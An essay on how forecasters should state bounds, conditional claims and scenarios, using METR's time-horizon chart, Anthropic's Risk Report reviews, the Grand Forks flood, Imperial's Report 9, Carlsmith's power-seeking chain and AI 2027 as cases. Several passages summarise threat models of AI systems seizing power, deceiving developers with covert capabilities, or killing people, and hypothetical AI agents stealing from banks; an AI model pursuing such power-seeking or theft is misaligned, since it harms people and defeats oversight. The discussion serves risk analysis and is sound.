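METR's chart of time horizons is among the most quoted evidence on how fast AI is improving. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. "Length" means how long a skilled person takes, though the AI is usually several times faster. The task set METR used until the autumn of 2026 had about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of these tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

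METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the success rate reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 1.2 hours. A model with a "12-hour horizon" may therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

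The estimates became less certain as models approached the top of the task set. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval runs from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate.

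The intervals are lopsided because the set has few long tasks, and none over 30 hours. METR calculates an interval by drawing many random samples of its tasks and fitting the curve again to each. If a sample leaves out most of the long tasks that the model failed, the fitted curve can extend to 60 hours. The lower end of the interval is a reasonable lower bound for tasks like these. The upper end mainly reflects the shortage of long tasks, and METR did not believe that Opus 4.5 could manage 20 hours.

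Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the measurable range. In a March 2026 note, METR tried counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without a few failures on easy tasks to fit. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Both figures are well inside the published interval. By May 2026, METR had noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

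Readers often miss these limits. In METR's January note, one of the chart's creators complained that people overstate its precision, and admitted to having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The note also corrects the misreadings that a time horizon is how long an AI can work unsupervised and that it applies to all kinds of work. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

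Another common mistake is to treat the horizon as a measure of how good AI is in general. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, when only the length of the tasks had doubled. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

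A writer can say how fast time horizons are growing with more confidence than how long any one of them is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the growth rate also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

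*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's main figures, the models fail about half of the tasks of that length, and the headline omits this.

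Some critics think that even the lower ends of METR's intervals are too high for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at 80% success. An extrapolation from METR's data gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for research tasks inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks that OpenAI staff gave the models may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, so the models' failures do not set an upper bound on what they can do. But the comparison is a good reason not to present METR's figures as a lower bound for work in general. METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work.

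A careful statement would have been: "Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks is at least 5 hours, and the best estimate is 12 hours. The set has too few long tasks to give a useful upper bound."

### "Cannot be ruled out"

"Cannot be ruled out" means that the evidence does not show an outcome's probability, or a model's ability, to be below some level. The phrase gives no best estimate, and it is easier to justify when less is known, because poor evidence rules out very little. Teigen cites it as a phrase too indeterminate to be useful.

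In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In one of its trials, people who planned how to acquire a bioweapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone.

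Time kept the distinction, quoting Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that they could not rule it out. Axios turned a decision about safeguards into a finding about the model when it wrote that Anthropic had classified the model as Level 3 on a four-point scale, meaning that it posed significantly higher risk. The mistake is understandable, because the safeguards and the level of danger shared a name, and companies do not usually take precautions against dangers they have not found. Anthropic could have made the mistake less likely by stating its best estimate alongside the decision: "We think Opus 4 probably does (or does not) have this ability, but our tests cannot settle it, so we are applying the safeguards anyway."

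Conversely, when a developer says that a risk is low, readers may take this as an upper bound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they did not accept the claim as an upper bound. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

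METR agreed the risk was low but found the evidence inadequate, and a headline that reported only one of these findings would be true but misleading. The reviewers' reason for agreeing is just as important. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training, so the estimate could be out of date as soon as a more capable model appears. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

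METR reviewed another part of the same report with much more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Here too, readers need to know that crossing the threshold is a warning and does not mean a catastrophe is likely.

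"Cannot rule out" is informative when it comes with numbers. In its March note, METR estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, and added that it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. Readers learn both the best estimate and how far off it might be.

### The 49-foot forecast at Grand Forks

Readers can also mistake an ordinary estimate for an upper bound. In late February 1997 the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, would crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if precipitation was normal. The city prepared its levees for a crest a few feet higher than that. In April the river reached just over 54 feet, flooded much of the city, forced most of its roughly 50,000 residents to leave and caused billions of dollars in damage.

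Roger Pielke Jr., who studied how people had used the forecast, found that some had taken 49 feet as exact and some as a maximum, while others had allowed for error. The format may have encouraged people to read 49 as a maximum, because it was the higher of the two numbers. It was also close to the crest of the 1979 flood, which the city had survived. Mandel and Kelly's participants, by contrast, tended to treat a bare quantity as a minimum, so an author cannot assume that readers will all make the same mistake.

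The Weather Service could have estimated the error from its earlier forecasts. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver puts the margin at about 9 feet in either direction, which he says gave the water about a 35% chance of topping levees built for 51 feet. He reports that the forecasters worried people would lose confidence if the forecast mentioned any uncertainty.

Better wording might not have saved the city, since nobody knows whether officials could have built the levees high enough in time. But the forecast of "49 feet" left out the number they most needed. It could have read: "Our best estimate is 49 feet if precipitation is normal. This is not a maximum. Forecasts like this can be wrong by 9 feet, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the river will rise above 51 feet."

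### A template for bounds

A bound is much harder to misread if the author states five things. The examples below are invented.

| What to state | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bound | "AI agents stole at least $40 million from banks last year." | "The agent pays the wrong account in less than 1% of transfers (95% upper bound)." |
| Its direction | "The real total is probably higher." | "The real rate may be much lower." |
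| What sets it | "We counted only the thefts that banks reported." | "It made no mistakes in 300 independent simulated transfers." |
| The best estimate, or its absence | "We cannot estimate the total, because nobody knows what share of thefts banks report." | "Our best estimate is 0.1%, from the agent's record in similar work." |
| What lies beyond it | "If banks report half of all thefts, the total is $80 million." | "We did not test what happens when a fraudster tries to trick the agent, and the rate could then be above 1%." |

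The fourth item is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful, because readers who are not given a best estimate tend to use the bound as one. An author with room for only one number should usually give the best estimate. If there is none, the sentence that states the bound should at least explain why it is a bound, as in "Banks reported $40 million in thefts by AI agents last year, and nobody knows how many they did not report."

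## Stating what would happen if a condition held

A conditional claim sets bounds on the unconditional probability of an outcome, but they are often very wide. In the bank example, a 20% chance that banks drop human review and a 50% chance of the theft if they do leave its overall probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. The lower end assumes that the theft never happens while review stays in place, and the upper end that it always does. In general:

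P(Y|X) P(X) ≤ P(Y) ≤ P(Y|X) P(X) + 1 − P(X)

The gap between the two ends is 1 − P(X), the probability that the condition does not hold. The less likely the condition, the less the claim tells readers about what will happen:

| Chance that banks drop review | Possible range for the chance of the theft |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 1–99% |
| 20% | 10–90% |
| 90% | 45–55% |

An author can spare readers from guessing the overall risk by giving the probability of the condition and the probability of the outcome with and without it: "We think there is a 20% chance that banks will drop review. The chance of the theft is 50% if they do and 1% if they don't, or about 11% overall."

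An author may have good reason not to estimate how likely a condition is when the readers will decide whether it holds. A regulator considering whether to require human review needs to compare the 50% with the 1%, and has little use for the 11%. The author can write, "The chance is 50% if banks drop review and 1% if they keep it. Whether they keep it depends on regulators, and we do not estimate how likely that is." This comparison helps the regulator only if review itself causes the difference. If the banks that drop review are also careless in other ways, forcing them to keep it will lower the chance by less than 49 percentage points.

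An author who has studied only one case should say so, as in "We have not estimated the chance of the theft if banks keep review." Otherwise many readers will assume that the theft cannot happen in the other case. Linguists call this habit *conditional perfection*. For example, people who hear "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" also infer "if you don't, I won't".

### Whether readers keep the "if"

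There is very little experimental evidence on whether readers of a forecast take its condition into account. Psychologists have studied "if" sentences for decades, but mostly with simple statements such as "If the card is yellow, it has a circle on it." Many people take the probability of such a sentence to be the chance that a yellow card has a circle, which is the conditional reading. Others take it to be the chance that a card is yellow and has a circle. Someone who read the bank claim in the second way would take the author's 50% to be the chance that banks drop review *and* the theft happens, when that chance is 10%.

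These experiments do not show how often a newspaper reader misreads "50% if banks drop review" as "50%". A simple test would show people the conditional sentence, ask how likely the author thinks the theft is, and include "can't tell from the text" among the answers. Until someone runs this test on a large sample, the best evidence comes from public cases, which show how the mistake happens but not how common it is, because people remember the cases that went wrong.

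### Report 9 and the retraction that never happened

The best-documented case began on 16 March 2020, when a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published projections of the covid epidemic. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, simulated individuals who met others at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They ran the model for several policies:

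| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Where the report gives the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No control measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | About 510,000 (410,000–550,000 with other infection rates) | Main text |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households, and distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 | Main text |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities, repeated as needed over two years | 5,600–48,000 | Tables only |

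The government announced stricter measures the same day and a full lockdown a week later. Ferguson talked from the start about what would happen under suppression. In *Covid-19*, a BMJ news story of 17 March, Mahase quoted him as saying that the stricter plan might mean tens of thousands of deaths, or only a few thousand, but the headline gave 260,000. The Herald reported that Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told MPs that the measures should keep deaths below 20,000.

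On 25 March the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Ferguson for a projection of deaths. He said that deaths were "unlikely to exceed about 20,000" with "effectively a lockdown" (*Oral evidence*, 2020), and attributed this figure to the 16 March report.

The next day, The Washington Times (2020) called his testimony a "startling turnaround" from an earlier prediction of up to 500,000 deaths. It attributed the change to new data and cited an Oxford study suggesting that half the population might already have been infected, but Ferguson had told the committee that the study did not fit the data. The reporter treated the two numbers as forecasts of the same thing, although the article's last paragraph said that the 500,000 deaths would happen if the UK did nothing.

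Ferguson replied on Twitter that his team had not revised its estimates of how deadly the virus was, and that the death toll without controls would still be about 500,000. The Washington Examiner's *‘Confusion’* (2020) printed his explanation, and National Review (2020), a conservative magazine, pointed readers to the totals in the report's tables. On 28 March, The Washington Times set out all three branches, but called the 500,000 "the high end of a model". This was a new mistake, because 510,000 was the model's central result for one policy, not the top of a range of predictions for what would happen.

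Some journalists reported the estimates correctly from the start. The Independent wrote that the lockdown could cap deaths at 20,000, and credited the figure to the March report. But in November, The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) found people still sharing the 500,000 figure as if it were a failed prediction.

The wording of Report 9 contributed to the mistake. It introduces the first branch with "In the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", which states the condition well and tells readers that it probably won't hold. But the 510,000 figure comes several sentences later, with only the words "in an unmitigated epidemic, we would predict". Anyone who quotes only that sentence repeats the word "predict" without the warning that the condition is unlikely. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, a critical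 article, quotes the sentence and calls it a prediction. CEBM's *UK assessments*, a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, mentions the absence of control measures but omits "unlikely" and the assumption about behaviour.

The bigger problem was that the prose gave no death toll for suppression. It said only that deaths would be much lower than in an uncontrolled epidemic. Someone who had skipped the tables would have met the 20,000 for the first time in Ferguson's testimony, and could easily have thought it was new. The report could have put all the branches together:

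> We do not expect Britain to do nothing. If it did nothing, and nobody changed their behaviour, about 510,000 people would die. Mitigation would reduce deaths to about 250,000. Suppression, started early and repeated whenever cases rose, would reduce them to between 5,600 and 48,000 over two years.

### What the later deaths test

The actual death toll cannot refute the estimate of 510,000 deaths, because the condition never held. Spiked's *Why is anyone still listening to Neil Ferguson?* (2020) pointed to Sweden, which did not lock down and had 4,350 deaths by the end of May. But Sweden did not meet the condition either. Its government banned large gatherings and many Swedes stayed at home voluntarily, and the estimate assumes neither.

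Sweden does support a different criticism. If people would have protected themselves without being ordered to, fewer than 510,000 would have died without a lockdown, so subtracting the real toll from 510,000 exaggerates how many lives the lockdown saved. Ferguson and colleagues thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour anyway, but gave no projection for that case. A government deciding whether to order a lockdown needed that projection more than one that assumed nobody would react.

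Other researchers can still test the model's assumptions. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files for reproducing the report's tables, so researchers can change the inputs, for example to match when Britain actually locked down.

The 20,000 figure is different because Britain did lock down. Deaths passed 20,000 in late April 2020. By 6 May the UK had the highest toll in Europe, according to Fortune (2020), and by January 2021 more than 100,000 people had died. Ferguson later called the delay in locking down the government's "biggest mistake", according to Times Higher Education's *Neil Ferguson* (2020). In Report 9, the number of deaths depends heavily on timing. With all the suppression measures and an infection rate of 2.4, the total is 8,700 deaths if distancing and closures begin at 60 new intensive-care cases a week, and 39,000 if they begin at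 400.

The delay helps to explain why the toll was higher than the report's lower totals, but it does not excuse Ferguson's testimony, which he gave two days after the lockdown began. His wording was also more optimistic than the evidence he cited. The report's main suppression table gives 20 totals for the full set of measures, and 10 of them are above 20,000. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*, a study that used the projections, treats 20,000 as the best estimate for this branch. Ferguson said that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000, which turned something like a central estimate into an upper bound. He did warn that the figure was not a detailed projection from the latest data.

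Deaths in the later waves are weaker evidence against Ferguson. The report's totals are for a scenario in which the full measures return whenever intensive-care cases rise, and are in place for more than half of the two years. He mentioned the lockdown to the committee, but did not say that the figure of 20,000 depended on the measures returning in this way for that long.

### Warnings that change what they warn of

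Report 9 helped to persuade the government to lock down, which made its own worst case less likely. Any influential warning can make the outcome it predicts less likely, which makes it hard for the author to decide what number to publish. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on forecasting, argues that authors should make conditional predictions instead.

Suppose the chance of a $100 million theft is 30% if nobody publishes a warning, and banks respond to a published estimate in proportion to its size. Publishing a probability *p* changes the real probability to 0.3 − 0.5*p*. Publishing 30% reduces it to 15%, so the estimate is too high once people have read it. But publishing 20% reduces it to 20%, so that estimate is correct. A reader of the essay points out in a comment that such a *fixed point* always exists if the real probability changes smoothly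 with the published one, so the problem is less paradoxical than it looks.

If people respond suddenly to a published estimate, there may be no fixed point. Suppose the risk is 30%, and banks will add safeguards that reduce it to 5% if the published figure is at least 15%. Publishing 10% leaves the risk at 30%, and publishing 20% reduces it to 5%, so no single estimate can be right. The conditional claim "30% without new safeguards, 5% with them" remains true however the banks respond. Even when a fixed point exists, the conditional claim is easier to make, because finding the fixed point requires knowing how readers will react.

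Many warnings leave the condition unstated. The same comment suggests reading many unconditional predictions as claims about the "default trajectory", but "default" has at least two meanings. It could mean that nobody does anything more about the danger, or that people respond as they usually do when a danger becomes obvious. "On the default course, the chance of catastrophe is 30%" is much gloomier in the second sense, because the chance is then 30% even with some effort to prevent the catastrophe.

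The philosopher Stefan Schubert calls the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster *sleepwalk bias*. He suggests that it arises because extrapolating a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because people often fail to distinguish a warning from a prediction. Schubert does not claim that societies never sleepwalk into disasters. Famous false alarms cannot show how large the bias is, because measuring it would require a representative sample of warnings, including those that people ignored and that came true.

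Schubert also noticed a weakness of the conditional form. Readers expect people to respond to a serious danger, so "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" may not alarm anyone. "There will probably be a disaster" is more alarming, which gives authors a motive to leave out the "if". A conditional that assumes a realistic response, such as "Even if banks add the safeguards they have announced, the chance is 15%", is harder to dismiss.

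The philosopher Toby Ord provides a good model for stating the condition behind an estimate. He told the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* that the chance humanity does not get through the next hundred years is about 1 in 6. In his book *The Precipice*, he explains that his estimates already allow for a serious response to the risks, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove in time. Taken literally, this means a 1 in 3 chance without the response and 1 in 6 with it. He adds that there might be time to remove the last bullet too, so the 1 in 6 is not fixed.

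When an estimate falls, the author should say why, because critics who see only the new number will assume that the earlier warning was too pessimistic, when it may have worked. In a later discussion of climate change, Ord distinguishes between risk that fell because people cut emissions and risk that turned out to be smaller because the climate is less sensitive than people had feared.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

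An author can also build an unconditional probability out of a series of conditional ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the danger that AI systems permanently take power from humans by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied them:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
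| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
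| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Quoting one row by itself can badly misrepresent the argument. The 40% in row 5, for example, is the chance that humans lose power *if* AI systems have already done enormous damage. The chance that the first five premises all come true is 5.4%.

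The total covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, so the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI must be at least as high. The total is also sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. Raising the first five to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 45% increases it from 5.1% to 9.7%. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell from it what he changed his mind about.

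In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that long chains of stages make the final probability too low. The multiplication is valid, but Soares argues that people do not raise the later probabilities enough. If the first few stages of a forecast come true, whoever chose them probably understands the subject, so the later stages become more likely too. People also tend to leave out other routes to the same outcome.

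The number of steps matters most to people who are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Someone who puts every premise at 50% gets a 12.5% chance of catastrophe from three premises and 1.6% from six. Reversing the argument has an even larger effect. If three things must all go right for humanity to *survive*, the same person gets a 12.5% chance of survival, and so an 87.5% chance of catastrophe.

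Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require several things to be true, and that nobody should judge the chance of, for example, winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark attacks in one step. He thought an author should divide the argument where it naturally divides and make any factor that links several premises a separate premise. He agreed that success in the early stages should raise confidence in the later ones. But he doubted that most of the risk came from routes his premises missed, and he did not think that everyone could survive only in the way Soares described.

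Carlsmith had a shorter version with three premises: the systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones cause a catastrophe. This also gave him about 5%. Soares put the same three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The length of the chain therefore cannot explain most of their disagreement, although Carlsmith may have chosen the figures for his shorter version with the 5% already in mind.

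Anyone who publishes an estimate based on a chain of conditional probabilities can check it by estimating the overall probability again with fewer premises, and then from the conditions for avoiding the outcome. If the answers are far apart, the author should report the range, because the product of a single chain will look more exact than it is.

### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

Taken literally, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) puts the probability that everyone dies at 100% if anyone builds a superintelligence. The probability of extinction is then at least as high as the probability that anyone builds one. The title does not give how likely that is, so someone could accept its claim and still think extinction unlikely because they expect governments to ban the technology or engineers to fail to build it.

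Some critics, such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, keep the "if". Others complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the condition as nearly certain.

This complaint has some basis. In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares gave an 85% chance that dangerous systems would be feasible by 2070, and wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected. The word "anyone" also makes the condition easier to meet, because only one developer has to succeed, whereas a long chain of conditions requires every one to hold. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of building a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

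Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence could be built, but not that it inevitably will be. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it, which would be pointless if they thought that nothing could prevent it. They also believe that somebody will probably build it if governments do not intervene, a second conditional that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits. With invented numbers, suppose that governments have a 40% chance of stopping everyone, that otherwise somebody has a 90% chance of building it, and that everyone then dies. The probability of extinction by this route is 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 54%. Yudkowsky and Soares could consistently believe this figure, or a much lower one, which might surprise many people who hear "everyone dies".

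The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't say how likely anyone is to build it. An article or interview has room to add that. Someone who shares the book's view could write, "If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, I expect everyone to die. I think somebody will build one unless governments prevent it, and they still can."

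## Publishing a detailed scenario

A scenario's probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps, as with Carlsmith's chain of premises. Carlsmith published the product, but scenario writers rarely do, and readers who have to judge for themselves tend to find a detailed story more probable than it is.

### Why detail is convincing

The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described an imaginary woman called Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this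 error the *conjunction fallacy*.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to forecasting AI. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference about events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. An invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Some critics think the students' answers were reasonable, because someone who sees both options may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". That objection does not apply to the analysts, because none of them saw both questions.

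Suppose an author illustrates the danger of bank theft with a short story: "In March 2028 banks drop human review to cut costs. In May an agent steals more than $100 million." The author thinks there is a 20% chance that banks drop review at all, a 5% chance that they do it in March 2028 if they do it, a 60% chance that cost is then the reason, and a 3% chance that the theft then follows in May. The probability of the whole story is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. The author puts the chance of such a theft happening by any route by the end of 2029 at 10.8%, 600 times as high.

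A story can therefore illustrate a serious risk fairly even if it will almost certainly not happen as written. Some readers will mistakenly believe the story because its details fit together, while others will show that one detail is improbable and mistakenly dismiss the whole risk.

### What AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the most widely read AI scenario, describes a company called OpenBrain whose AI learns to automate coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. China steals the model, and an AI race with the United States follows. The scenario has two endings. In one, the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and manages to make its AI safe.

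Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained what they had meant by the scenario in a podcast interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. On the main points, such as whether the AI would turn against people and how governments would react, they wrote what they considered most likely. But they also had to fill in details, such as the AI's particular goal, and Lifland recalled thinking that the goal they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

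A scenario that follows the most likely course at every step can leave out events that are likely to happen at some point. Lifland pointed out that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, then in any given month it most likely won't happen. A story built that way would contain no such event in two years, although the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. He thought that AI 2027 probably had too few strange events, but each additional one would have given critics something else to call absurd.

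Most readers didn't realise that 2027 was the authors' *mode*, the year they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive. The authors define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

### Mode, median and median parameters

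Forecasts of when something will happen are usually lopsided, because a delay can be much longer than expected but cannot be shorter than zero. This separates the mode from the median. Suppose an author writing at the end of 2026 is sure that banks will drop human review eventually, and that a huge theft will follow. The author thinks that the first step will take 1, 2 or 6 years and the second another 1, 2 or 8 years, with each possibility equally likely and the two steps independent. That gives nine equally likely dates for the theft:

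| | Theft 1 year later | Theft 2 years later | Theft 8 years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review ends in 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 |
| Review ends in 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Review ends in 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2040 |

The mode is 2029, the only year that appears twice. The median is 2033, with four of the nine dates before it and four after. The author could also take the median delay for each step, which is 2 years in both cases, and run the model once with those values, which gives 2030. This *output with median parameters* can be far from the median of all the possible outcomes, as it is here.

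All three dates are correct summaries of one belief. But an author who sets the story in 2029 believes there is a two in three chance that the theft will come later. And if the author publishes the story this year and the median next year, anyone who compares the two dates will report a four-year delay, even though the author's belief has not changed.

The gap in this example is no larger than those in real forecasts. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows AGI forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where the public makes predictions. Both curves peaked during 2027 or at its very end, but had a median of 2031.

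### The "delayed" apocalypse of January 2026

In late 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, published a new forecasting model. In January several newspapers reported that the nonprofit's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expected AI to destroy humanity later than he had predicted. The Guardian opened its story by reporting that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the Irish Examiner ran the same story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

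The AI Futures Project replied with a post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that corrects the mistakes. Reporters had compared the old mode with the new model's output on median parameters, or with Kokotajlo's new median. They had also attributed to Kokotajlo a model run on the project's website that used Lifland's parameters, which gave later dates. Some had implied that the project was once confident of 2027. The project conceded that the comparison was an easy mistake to make, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default and wrote to the contact address of each publication. One replied and denied that anything was wrong.

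Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right that the estimates had become later. For automated coding, they were not far wrong about how much, since AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports a median roughly 3–5 years later than the April model's. Their serious error was to report a revised estimate as a failed prediction. The Independent did this while quoting a post in which Kokotajlo said, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

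### Whether the authors invited the misreading

Critics of the project put much of the blame on its presentation, and they have a good case. The title is a year, and the website's description, shown when someone shares the link, is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast". In the foreword, the authors called the story their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They backed it with research supplements and a simulation. They also wrote that it was "one of many possible futures", but a reader could accept that and still think 2027 was the date the authors expected.

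The information that would have corrected this was elsewhere. Kokotajlo's later median was in the site's first footnote and in some of his social media posts. The fullest explanation was in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario to make it more engaging. He reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and that other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team thought there was about an 80% chance that things would go more slowly. Most people who opened the website would not have seen this description, which is very different from a "best guess".

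Sympathetic experts also read the story as a forecast. MIRI's response, whose author largely agreed with the story, says that the AI 2027 team predicted a strong chance that all humans would be effectively dead in six years.

*AI 2027* kept its date for practical reasons. The authors chose 2027 when it was Kokotajlo's median, and it was still his mode when the median moved. Lifland told Filan that shifting the events by a year or two would have been a lot of work, and Alexander admitted that the date "would be annoying to change". They also thought that a later date would have had nearly the same implications. These reasons justify leaving the story unchanged, but adding a clarifying note beside the title would have taken almost no effort. They added one to the foreword on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then the year was well established, and the note did not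 prevent the newspaper stories that appeared about six weeks later.

The second ending did not convey uncertainty about the date either. Lifland included it partly because a single ending might make the team look more confident than it was. But the two endings share the same 2027 and differ in what people do about a dangerous AI, so they show readers only that the outcome is uncertain.

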